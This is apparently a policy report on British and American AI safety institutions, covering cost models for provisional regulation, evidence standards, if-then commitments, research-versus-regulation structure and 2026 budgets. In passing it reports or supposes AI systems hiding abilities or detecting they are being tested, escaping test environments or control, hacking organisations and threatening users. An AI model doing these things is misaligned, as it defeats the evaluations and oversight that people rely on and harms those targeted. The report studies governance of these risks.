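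19d + 7(1 − d) = 7 + 12d

If the answer comes halfway through the period, d is 0.5, and waiting costs 13.5 while the temporary rule costs 13, both much better than 19. If the answer comes after 90% of the period has passed, the temporary rule costs 17.8, so most of the value of the research is lost. A taskforce choosing between a rough answer in two years and a thorough one in eight should give serious weight to this loss from delay.

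If the government cannot repeal the rule, it pays 19 whatever the research finds, so research into this question is a waste of money once the rule has passed. Waiting costs 7 + 13d, which is cheaper unless d is above about 0.92. The same rule is slightly better than waiting if the government can repeal it and much worse if it can't. Research and a reversible rule support each other, because the rule limits the harm while scientists work and their findings show whether to keep it.

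Politicians don't always keep a promise to repeal a rule. At d = 0.5, the temporary rule is better than waiting only if the government is at least 92% likely to drop it when research shows that the danger isn't real. Few governments could honestly promise that. Making the rule expire unless Parliament renews it would help, because its supporters would then have to win a vote to keep it.

The example also suggests why a low-cost reporting duty can be worthwhile even if it prevents no harm. Suppose research would produce an answer at d = 0.8, but incident reports bring it forward to d = 0.5. The cost of waiting then falls from 17.4 to 13.5, so a reporting duty that cost 2 would save almost twice that amount.

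### Other numbers

The best policy depends on the probabilities and harms. In this table, the rule still costs 15 and prevents 80% of the harm, and research still produces an answer halfway through.

| Probability of danger | Harm if real | Never regulate | Permanent rule | Wait for the answer | Temporary rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 16 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 19 | 13.5 | 13 |
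| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 17 | 7.5 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 17 | 6.1 | 9.6 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 | 55 | 121.5 | 49 |

Waiting is best when the danger is unlikely or fairly small. When the danger is likely or very large, even a permanent rule is better than waiting. In the last row, a government that waited for research would lose more than twice as much as one that passed a permanent rule.

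A temporary rule is better than waiting if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose the rule costs 15 and would prevent 80% of the harm. If the harm is 100, the rule is justified when the probability that the danger is real exceeds 15/80, or about 19%. If the harm is 1,000, the threshold falls to 15/800, or about 2%. Knowing at the start whether the danger is real is most valuable near these thresholds, where it is most likely to save the government from an expensive mistake. It has no value if the harm is only 15, because the rule would then prevent just 12 and would not be worth adopting even if the danger were real.

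### What the example leaves out

Real research can be wrong. Suppose an answer comes at the start but is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. If the harm is 100, these errors raise the expected loss from 7 to 12 and lower the value of the research from 12 to 7, which still makes it worthwhile.

If the harm is 1,000, the same research is worth nothing, because a sensible government would keep the rule whatever the researchers found. Even when they find no danger, there is still a 6% chance that the danger is real, well above the 2% at which the rule is justified. Research could change the decision only if it were wrong less than about 7% of the time. Tests that may miss hidden abilities are therefore a poor basis for lifting a rule against the worst dangers, even if they are useful for smaller ones. For the worst dangers, a taskforce also gains more by making its methods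 reliable than by running more tests with its current ones.

The assumption that harm is spread evenly is convenient but doubtful. If nearly all the harm would come late in the period, a government loses little by waiting, provided it can pass the rule in time. If a catastrophe could come at any moment, one in the first year might leave nobody to use the research. Averaging also makes a 1% chance of losing everything equivalent to a certain loss of 1%, and few people would want their government to treat them as equal. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has the same weakness.

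Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more fundamental objection, that if nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, nobody can fill in the first column of the table. But officials only need to judge whether the probability is above or below the break-even point, and for many harms they can. For the largest harms, that point is so low that reasonable people will disagree about whether the probability exceeds it, and calculation won't settle the disagreement.

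### How much evidence to demand

People argue more about standards of proof than about probabilities. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors called for "evidence-based AI policy" and wrote that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures. Gavin Newsom had made a similar demand when he vetoed California's SB 1047.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding more evidence before regulating can delay the rules that would produce it. They recall that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades calling for more research before any action was taken. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence".

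They also argue that the evidence is skewed. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Harms that are easy to measure get more study than those that aren't. A good record can also mislead, as when nine successful flights helped lead engineers to neglect warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Much of the research also comes from companies that regulation would affect.

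Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including registering frontier models, independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they credited the European Union with nine of the 15 in full, and Britain with only one, its AI institute.

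Some of Casper and colleagues' criticism is weaker. They complain that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to industry. Readers deserved to know this, but it does not show that the article was wrong. AI is also not yet a repeat of tobacco. Cigarette makers denied a harm that had already killed many people, whereas much of the evidence about future AI does not yet exist, so nobody can be hiding it. Casper and colleagues also call the risk of extra paperwork "practically negligible", but it might be significant for a ten-person company.

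They have a better answer to the worry that process rules lead to overregulation. They argue that stricter rules would follow only if the information from process rules persuaded policymakers, and they doubt that a democracy needs to be protected from having that information.

By July 2025, when Bommasani and a larger group returned to the subject in *Science*, the two sides had moved much closer. The group acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and proposed ways for policy to produce more of it. It recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers from legal action. Researchers who study misuse often have to break a model's safeguards, which violates most companies' terms of service. In August 2026, *The 2026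 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, also recommended that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers that generates evidence.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about substantive rules. Bommasani's group wants evidence of marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines. AISI's virus experiment with novices measured this. Marginal risk is a fair test for weapons advice, but it makes less sense for loss of control, such as a model escaping from a test environment, because there is no older technology to compare with.

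The worked example supports part of each position. With harm of 100 and an answer due halfway through, a rule that the government can drop is worth having once the danger is about 19% likely, and one that it can't drop at about 32%. So Bommasani's group is right that more committal measures need stronger evidence. But both figures are far below what a scientist would accept as proof, and with harm of 1,000 they fall to about 2% and 4%. It is therefore a mistake to demand something close to scientific certainty before acting on a very large danger.

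### Rules that wait for a test result

Some companies and officials hope to avoid this argument by agreeing in advance on what evidence will count. In an "if-then" commitment, a developer or government states that it will take a certain precaution if a test shows that a model has a certain ability. A developer might promise that if a model can guide an amateur through growing a virus, it will not release the model until its safeguards have withstood a month of expert attacks. People who disagree about the danger can accept the same commitment, because those who think the danger unlikely expect never to have to take the precaution.

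India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised these commitments as practical in his foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues. The report also describes companies behaving roughly as supporters hope. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models without waiting for proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

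Critics object that companies move their triggers. A company that wrote its own trigger can rewrite it, and has the strongest reason to do so when a valuable model is about to set it off. The change may be honest, because what people have learned since may show that a two-year-old threshold was badly worded, but outsiders will struggle to tell a correction from a weakened commitment. The company may also judge for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with its threshold for faster AI research. The trigger may also fail to go off if the model detects that it is being tested.

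A government could address some of this by putting the trigger in law, having someone other than the developer run the test, and allowing changes only after public notice. It would still need to have the rule ready when the trigger was met. A bill might take two years, and at the pace AISI measured in February, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become more than 30 times as long in that time. In the worked example, if research finds a real danger, each tenth of the period that Parliament then spends legislating adds 6.5 to the cost.

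*Radical Optionality* argues for building the capacity to govern AI now, whether optimists or pessimists prove right. One way to do this is to pass a rule that stays dormant until an independent test triggers it. Legislators would have to write it before they knew exactly what form the danger would take, which is why SB 53 missed the OpenAI hack. A dormant rule therefore needs a quick procedure for changing its details, but a government under pressure could use the same procedure to change the trigger.

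## Whether one body should do both research and regulation

If a rule takes effect only when a test triggers it, somebody has to run the test and somebody has to enforce the rule. AISI could run the test but has no enforcement powers. Parliament could give it those powers, or create a separate regulator and leave AISI to its research. The choice affects how much companies tell the government, and whether anyone still has time for research once there are rules to enforce.

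### Independence, authority and capture

A public body is independent if its staff can choose their research topics and publish their findings without permission from ministers or the companies they study. It has authority if it can legally demand information and penalise a company that refuses or breaks a rule. Capture happens when a body that should oversee an industry starts to serve the industry's interests. This rarely takes bribery, because officials may depend on the companies for information, hope to work for them one day, or just hear the companies' side more often than anyone else's.

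Research and regulation are hard to combine in one body, because people share more with someone who can't punish them. In 1975 the American aviation regulator, which can suspend a pilot's licence, invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many of them distrusted it. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the scheme the next year and removes their names before passing anything on. AISI's relations with AI companies also depend on trust, and a company that expected a fine might let only its lawyers talk to AISI.

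But companies can also refuse to deal with a body that has no powers. NASA's scheme works partly because a separate regulator can punish pilots, and usually waives the penalty for an unintentional mistake if the pilot reports it promptly. AISI has no such regulator to rely on. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI can no longer count on companies' goodwill after the access dispute of September 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't oblige a company to act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's.

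Staying out of regulation doesn't prevent capture either. In a House of Commons letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah asked Narayan about Matt Clifford, who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research. Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to remain chair, which Onwurah called "a clear conflict of interest". She didn't accuse him of impropriety in the letter. Although the agency doesn't regulate anyone, it makes funding decisions and holds information that an AI company would find valuable.

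### The argument for separation

Supporters of separation often cite the US Atomic Energy Commission. From 1954 the commission had to both promote nuclear power and license reactors. By the early 1970s, critics believed it was putting growth first. At public hearings, scientists from the commission's own laboratories expressed doubts that emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown, and critics accused the commission of having discouraged them from speaking. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving the development of nuclear power to a new energy agency and licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

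This precedent is weaker support for separating research from regulation than it first appears, because Congress separated promotion from regulation. It gave the new regulator its own research office so that it would not have to rely on the industry's studies. Following that example, British ministers could let AISI both study and regulate AI, but they would have to keep it separate from anyone whose job was to promote the technology. At present, however, Jade Leung works for both AISI and the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which exists mainly to promote adoption and growth. Coleman and Lawrence report that Ollie Ilott, one of AISI's founding directors, now runs that taskforce, and they welcome this because it should help the two bodies work together. That may be true while AISI is an advisory institute, but if it became a regulator, the same links would make it hard to trust.

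A better argument for separation is that it would protect trust between AISI and the companies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper written with people from industry, universities and civil society, recommends that AISI become an independent technical body and never a regulator. It compares AISI with the National Physical Laboratory, which companies respect for its measurements. In this view, AISI would lose that kind of respect if it enforced rules.

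The paper also recommends that AISI share what it learns with existing regulators, so that they can hold developers to their safety commitments. This recommendation is sensible, but it undermines the first argument. A company that knows AISI will pass its findings to a regulator has almost as much reason to be guarded with AISI as it would if AISI were the regulator. NASA avoids this problem by removing names from reports, which works because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. But there are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could usually guess which one an anonymous report was about.

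Clark gave a different reason for caution in 2023. He wrote that most policy initiatives are caught up in "quiet power struggles" inside government, and that proposing regulations is a good way to make enemies. This could damage research. A department trying to attract data centres, for example, may resent a taskforce that wants tighter rules for the companies building them, and block its budget or its access to secret information. Clark thought the prime minister's approval might protect the taskforce. AISI has a better chance of getting that approval now that it sits in the prime minister's office, but could lose it at the next election or reshuffle.

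Regulation also has deadlines. If a law gives a regulator 30 days to decide whether a company may release a model, the regulator's scientists will spend those 30 days on the decision, and a study of whether models hide their abilities will have to wait.

### The argument for combination

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children who worked in mills, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that a government needs institutions with deep expertise as well as laws.

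The inspectorate's history supports combining the two roles more strongly than Narayan said. Inspectors could enter a mill and question the people in it, and they had to report regularly to the home secretary. Their reports helped build the case for an 1844 Act that required mill owners to fence off dangerous machinery. So the people who enforced the law also discovered what was wrong with it. But a mill inspector could see that a machine had no fence, while an inspector at an AI company can read every document and still not know whether the model is safe.

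Britain also has the opposite problem from 1833, when Parliament had laws and nobody to enforce them. Narayan has more than a hundred technical experts but no law on frontier models for them to enforce. Breese reports that shortly before the speech, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law and a lack of data centres already made it impossible to build superintelligence in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. In any case, Narayan's argument does not apply to models that companies build abroad, which are the ones AISI tests.

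The European Union's AI Office is the closest example of a body that does both research and regulation. It is part of the European Commission, which can demand information about a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also formally alert the office to a dangerous model. A scientific finding can therefore lead directly to an investigation, whereas in Britain it leads to a discussion with the company.

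The European office shares a weakness that critics saw in the Atomic Energy Commission, because the European Commission set it up in 2024 to encourage AI development in Europe as well as to enforce the law. Its enforcement powers are four months old, so it is too early to know whether companies will share less information with it than with AISI.

Campaigners want other governments to combine research and regulation too. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, proposes making Britain's AISI the regulator, with powers to set and enforce safety standards. Its proposal for the United States would put a similar agency outside the Department of Commerce, further from officials who promote American business. The British proposal would have left AISI under the science and technology department, which the government has since abolished. A regulator within a department can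 suddenly be given a new minister and new priorities.

The best practical argument for combining research and regulation in one body is the shortage of experts. A regulator that judges models needs the same people as a research institute, so two organisations would compete to hire them and might duplicate each other's tests. Expertise also protects against regulatory capture. Clark warned that a government body without technical skills ends up believing whatever the industry's technical people tell it. A new regulator with plenty of lawyers but no engineers would be easier to fool than AISI, despite having more authority.

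As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger American centre with separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research. The directorates could share equipment and what they learn, and researchers would have their own managers. But all three directorates would answer to the same leaders, who would be tempted to borrow the researchers during emergencies, which happened every few weeks in the autumn of 2026.

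### The American centre in 2026

Staying out of regulation is not enough to keep a research body independent. The American centre, CAISI, has never been a regulator, yet its independence was not secure.

The government hired a new director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then, the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent body, has been its acting director. By August the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why.

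Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, describes an October plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

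ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, found that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously to protect people who still work there. Critics worry that the White House could politicise technical decisions, and that findings might be changed or played down to please AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in the public's interest.

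Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money than the $10 million a year it now gets. They have a point, because access to the president's staff gives officials authority beyond their legal powers. In September, Cairncross's office got leading companies to hold back models from British testers just by asking, which is more than AISI has ever achieved.

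The report contains no evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders can't check because the centre has stayed silent. The silence also does some harm by itself, because other laboratories can't learn from tests they never see, and Congress can't judge whether the companies are keeping to the "tremendous self-policing" that Trump asked of them in September. The administration has not said how it will monitor that pact. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but said that the president had asked his science council for a report on the risks.

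CAISSI therefore has neither legal authority nor much independence. This weakens the claim that a body can protect its independence just by staying out of regulation. CAISSI's staff needed protection from their own government at least as much as they needed the companies' trust.

Congress has considered two ways of putting the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would make the centre permanent under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise double its present funding. Obernolte thought this was too little, but he withdrew an amendment to raise it and another to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. He said the right figures would be clearer when the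 bill was ready for the full House. If the House passes the bill, it would still need to pass the Senate.

The second proposal is a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would write the centre into law, add provisions on the safety of frontier models, and override many state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). This is a much bigger trade-off, because state laws impose most of the binding duties that American developers now face. If the federal provisions were weaker than California's, the country would gain a permanent research centre but lose some of its regulation. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

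Support for a statute is broad. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* recommends permanent authorisation and well-paid, nonpartisan technical staff. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* would build on the centre's voluntary pre-release tests, and the company has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. OpenAI's support helps the centre but does not prove the centre's value, since any developer would like to deal with a single federal office that it already knows and that cannot fine it.

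A statute would make it harder for a president to close the centre or change its purpose, but it would not by itself have prevented most of what happened in 2026. To prevent that, Congress would also have to protect the director from dismissal without good reason, as far as the courts allow, and require the centre to publish its results unless it had a specific security reason not to.

### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

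British governments have twice tried to copy the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, first with the AI taskforce of 2023 and now with the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. Coleman and Lawrence attribute the original's success to clear targets (such as the number of doses delivered by a given date), a ring-fenced budget, quick approval from ministers, and a willingness to take risks. The Vaccine Taskforce ordered several types of vaccine before anybody knew which would work, accepting that some of the money might be wasted.

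These features suit regulation and research to different degrees.

| Feature | Regulatory work | Open-ended research |
|---|---|---|
| A target anyone can count | Suits some tasks. A regulator can count late reports or unfinished audits, but a rise in reported incidents may only mean that companies have become more honest | Suits very little. A target for papers or grants would encourage easy projects |
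| A ring-fenced budget | Useful, because ministers can't cut it to punish an unwelcome decision | Very useful, because it stops urgent work from using up the money |
| Fast approval by ministers | Useful in an emergency, but risky when writing rules | Useful for hiring people and buying computing power |
| Willingness to lose some bets | Dangerous when approving models, but reasonable for trying out a rule that is easy to repeal | Essential, since many projects will fail |

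The countable target is probably the best-known part of the model and the hardest to reuse. Everyone could agree on what counted as a delivered dose. A safety regulator succeeds when a disaster doesn't happen, but it may never know whether it prevented one. Researchers can set milestones, such as proving or disproving that a certain kind of debate defeats hidden errors, but these can't be added up into a total for a minister to announce.

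Approving rules quickly is risky because it cuts short consultation, in which companies, victims and outside scientists find mistakes that the drafters missed. A company can also challenge a rushed rule in court. Research is delayed mainly by hiring and buying equipment, which a minister can approve quickly without doing harm.

The independent medicines regulator, not the Vaccine Taskforce, decided whether the vaccines were safe. This mattered because the people who had risked public money on a vaccine had a strong reason to want it approved. Anyone who takes the Vaccine Taskforce as a model for AI should therefore want a separate regulator too. The case is strongest for the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which is supposed to get AI into public services quickly and will want to hear that it is safe.

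### Answering to Parliament

A body that works close to the prime minister also needs someone outside government to check on it. In Britain this is mostly the job of parliamentary committees. On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and nobody had confirmed the request until the week he wrote (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI had then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne wrote that this was not how Parliament expected public institutions to behave.

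His letter gives only one side. AISI had moved between departments that summer, so confusion is at least as likely an explanation as reluctance. AISI did give evidence on 13 October, on a panel with senior officials. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that former OpenAI and Anthropic employees spoke first, followed by four AI companies. MPs therefore waited about three months to question the government's own experts in public, over a summer when AI agents hacked real organisations. AISI's staff are civil servants, who by convention speak to committees on behalf of their ministers, so an AISI scientist who disagrees with government policy can't easily say so there.

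A law could change this by making AISI a separate legal body with a duty to report to Parliament, as the Tony Blair Institute paper recommends. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was supposed to become independent but never did, and the paper says this made it less effective. The paper suggests a better model in the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' health records. The guardian is independent of the health department by law and issues guidance, while a different body, the Information Commissioner's Office, has the power to enforce data protection law.

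Ministers have been noncommittal about giving AISI regulatory powers. In 2024 they were reportedly planning a bill to turn it into an arm's-length body. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Feryal Clark (2025) replied in a written answer, *AI Security Institute*, that the government wanted existing regulators to oversee most AI at the point where people use it. When a peer asked about binding regulatory functions three months later, Baroness Lloyd (2025), in an answer also titled *AI Security Institute*, stressed the institute's commitment to scientific research.

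Making the institute a statutory body has drawbacks. A statute takes up parliamentary time and fixes a remit that may soon be out of date. When Peter Kyle wanted AISI to work on criminal misuse in 2025, he could simply tell it to, but a minister might need a new Act to redirect a statutory body. An institute outside the prime minister's office might also find it harder to get his attention. But researchers are less secure when ministers can redirect their work. Kyle dropped AISI's work on bias just as easily, and another minister could stop its alignment research or its publications, as happened to publishing at CAISSI.

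Parliament could make AISI independent without making it a regulator, and give someone else the power to demand models. The Tony Blair Institute paper mentions giving ministers interim powers until the country is ready for a new regulator. Ministers could then order a company to hand over a model for AISI to test, and would have to defend the order in Parliament. This fits the view of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. The arrangement would give AISI the access it lacks without asking its scientists to punish anyone. But a minister who wants an American company's investment may never use the power.

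An independent regulator would be less exposed to that temptation. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for one in September, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). It would have to handle discrimination and privacy as well as dangerous models. AISI no longer works on bias and knows little about most of the businesses that use AI, so turning it into this regulator would mean rebuilding it. The new body would still need people who can tell when a developer's evidence is weak, and it would probably have to borrow them from AISI for some years.

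## Dividing money and staff

If a new regulator borrowed specialists from the AI Security Institute (AISI), AISI would have fewer people for its own work, and more money would only partly solve the problem. *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an AISI job advertisement from August 2026, lists a top salary of £145,000. The employer's pension contribution brings the cost to about £167,000 a year before national insurance. A hundred such people would cost about £17 million, roughly a quarter of the £66 million a year that AISI receives. AISI can therefore afford more specialists at the salaries it offers, but AI companies pay the same people far more, so its managers have to ration expert time more carefully than money.

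### Comparative advantage and additionality

An organisation has a comparative advantage in a task if it would give up less other work to do it than anyone else would. The economist David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Suppose a team at AISI could complete either 10 classified tests or 5 theoretical papers in a year, and a university group could complete either 1 test or 4 papers. AISI is better at both, but it would give up two tests for each paper, whereas the university would give up only a quarter of a test. If AISI does the tests and the university writes the papers, the country gets 10 tests and 4 papers. If they swap, it gets 1 test and 5 papers.

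Additionality is the share of a piece of work that would not have been done without the taskforce. If AISI gives a laboratory £1 million for a study, and the laboratory would have spent £600,000 on it anyway, the additionality is 0.4. Officials can only estimate this figure, because they never see what would have happened without the grant, and applicants have an incentive to say they would not have done any of the work.

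A taskforce should do a piece of work itself if it has a comparative advantage and nobody else would do it. If nobody else would pay for the work but others could do it while giving up less of their other work, the taskforce should fund them. If the work would happen anyway, the taskforce should usually neither do it nor fund it.

### Four kinds of work

Work that needs classified information is the easiest to justify doing inside government. To judge whether a model's answer would help somebody build a biological weapon, a tester may need to know what past weapons programmes got wrong, and few people outside government are allowed to read about that. Even the programme manager job that AISI advertised in August requires security clearance. American government laboratories hold similar secrets and could run similar tests, so some of this testing might happen without Britain, but Britain could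 not count on seeing the results.

AISI's advantage in work that needs company access is less secure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point to growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits, and METR, which is not part of any government, has studied Anthropic's internal data. A routine hacking test by AISI therefore adds less than it did in 2023, when few outsiders could run one, but it is still useful because ministers can question their own staff about the result. AISI probably adds most when a test needs both company access and government secrets.

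Universities have a comparative advantage in long-term theory. A mathematician there can spend three years on one problem without having to brief ministers, and Britain can use her proof without employing her. Companies have little reason to pay for such work, so grants can fund research that would not otherwise happen, although a well-known professor might have found the money elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) described the Alignment Project as support for "foundational research" of this kind.

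Grants also take up expert time. If two specialists each spent three hours on every application to the Alignment Project, the 800 or so applications would take about 4,800 hours, or three years of one person's work.

AISI already funds research, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri do not want it to become a research funder. Besides the Alignment Project, it runs a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. For bigger projects, such as verification technology, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a partnership with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, in which AISI would help set research priorities and lend its technical staff. This makes sense because the agency has more than three times AISI's annual budget, with £220 million this year according to a spending plan by the science department,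 DSIT (2026).

AISI would add less by drafting technical standards, because standards organisations already employ people who know how to run committees, and companies send staff to write drafts that suit them. AISI's advantage is in knowing which tests work. It can also influence practice without joining a committee. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other governments' institutes and independent testers already use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Running the same test with the same software makes their results much easier to compare. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also think AISI could act as an honest broker on technical questions because it belongs to neither the United States nor China. A company or an American agency would find that role difficult.

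### How existing bodies divide their effort

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for grants. According to ABC News, the American centre's $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's budget. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, it would be nearer a ninth.

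In 2024 the Canadian government announced CA$50 million over five years for its institute, and the European Commission planned to employ about 140 people in its AI Office. The European figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators, so it isn't comparable with AISI's count of technical staff.

| Body | Money | Staff | Published division of work | Year and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Britain | £66 million a year before the 2026 Budget | More than 100 technical staff | Teams by subject, such as cyber misuse, safeguards and alignment. No split between basic research and policy work | 2026, AI Security Institute |
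| CAISSI, United States | $10 million a year | – | No split | 2026, ABC News |
| AI Office, European Union | – | About 140 planned | Five units, one of them for AI safety. No split | 2024, European Commission |
| Canada's institute | CA$50 million over five years | – | Projects that researchers propose, and projects that the government directs | 2024, Canadian government |

Canada comes closest to a useful division, but it sorts projects by whether researchers or officials choose the question. This doesn't reliably separate fundamental research from near-term policy work, because researchers can propose narrow projects and officials can request fundamental ones.

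The AI Security Institute (AISI) would find it hard to work out from its organisation chart how its work is split between fundamental research and near-term policy. Its teams bring together machine-learning researchers, engineers, natural and social scientists, and policy staff, according to a job advertisement for team leaders. AISI's home page divides its work into "technical research" and "global impact", but technical research includes both testing the latest model and studying alignment. Grants don't show the split either. If AISI paid out £15 million in grants in a single year, that would be less than a quarter of its budget, and some of the money goes to fairly practical projects.

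AISI could still produce a rough figure by asking each team leader to estimate what share of staff time went on questions whose answers would remain useful after the model being tested was replaced. Leaders might overstate the share, but MPs would at least see whether it was rising or falling.

Clark's 2023 plan called for three engineers to get models running, two to maintain the computers, one person to look after the collection of tests, and 5 to 10 to build new ones. It also included a leader, two project managers and a communications specialist. Nobody would work full-time on theory or grants, which fits the low rank he gave to grants. Roughly a third of the staff of this testing organisation would only keep the models, computers and existing tests running.

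### The 2026 Budget

On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that the Budget of 28 October had provided £500 million, in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. Only part of the £500 million is for testing frontier models. The rest is for cyber defences that use AI and better protection for public services such as hospitals and schools.

The Prime Minister's Office did not itemise the sum. The four largest measures below come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and the two smaller ones come from Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026).

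| Measure | £ million |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including a £100 million laboratory | 165 |
| AISI | 120 |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 |
| Cyber security for public services | 24 |
| Total | 479 |

These measures probably make up most of the £500 million. AISI gets £120 million, about a quarter of the total, for testing, research and technical standards, but there is no published split among the three. HM Treasury also did not say how many years AISI's money would cover when it announced the package. Spread over three years, the money would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60%, and over four years by about 45%.

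The other measures change what AISI should do. The Agentic Security Unit will monitor AI agents that have escaped control and respond to incidents, so AISI may have fewer emergencies to handle once the unit is running. Until then, the unit may need AISI's advice and try to hire the same specialists. The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, but this does not replace AISI's tests of whether a model helps to create them. The laboratory will get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice its public funding, so, like AISI, it will have a reason to stay on good terms with these companies.

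### Scoring three projects

A taskforce could try to compare projects by estimating four numbers for each and multiplying them:

score = value if it works × chance of success × additionality × chance of arriving in time

In this invented example, three projects cost the same amount of money.

| Project | Value | Chance of success | Additionality | Chance of arriving in time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
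| Classified bioweapons evaluation | 100 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 64.8 |
| Alignment grants | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Technical standard | 60 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 21.6 |

The evaluation scores much higher, even though a successful alignment method would be worth ten times as much. But the grants would come first if their chance of success were above about 0.26, and at 0.3 instead of 0.1 they would score 75. Nobody can say whether a round of alignment grants has a 0.1 or a 0.3 chance of producing something important. The people with the best information are mostly alignment researchers, who may be too hopeful about their own subject.

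The other numbers are uncertain too. For the grants, reasonable people might put the value anywhere from 300 to 3,000, the chance of success from 0.03 to 0.3, the additionality from 0.3 to 0.8, and the chance of arriving in time from 0.2 to 0.8. The lowest figures give a score of about 0.5, and the highest give 576. The true score is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the range is too wide for a confident ranking.

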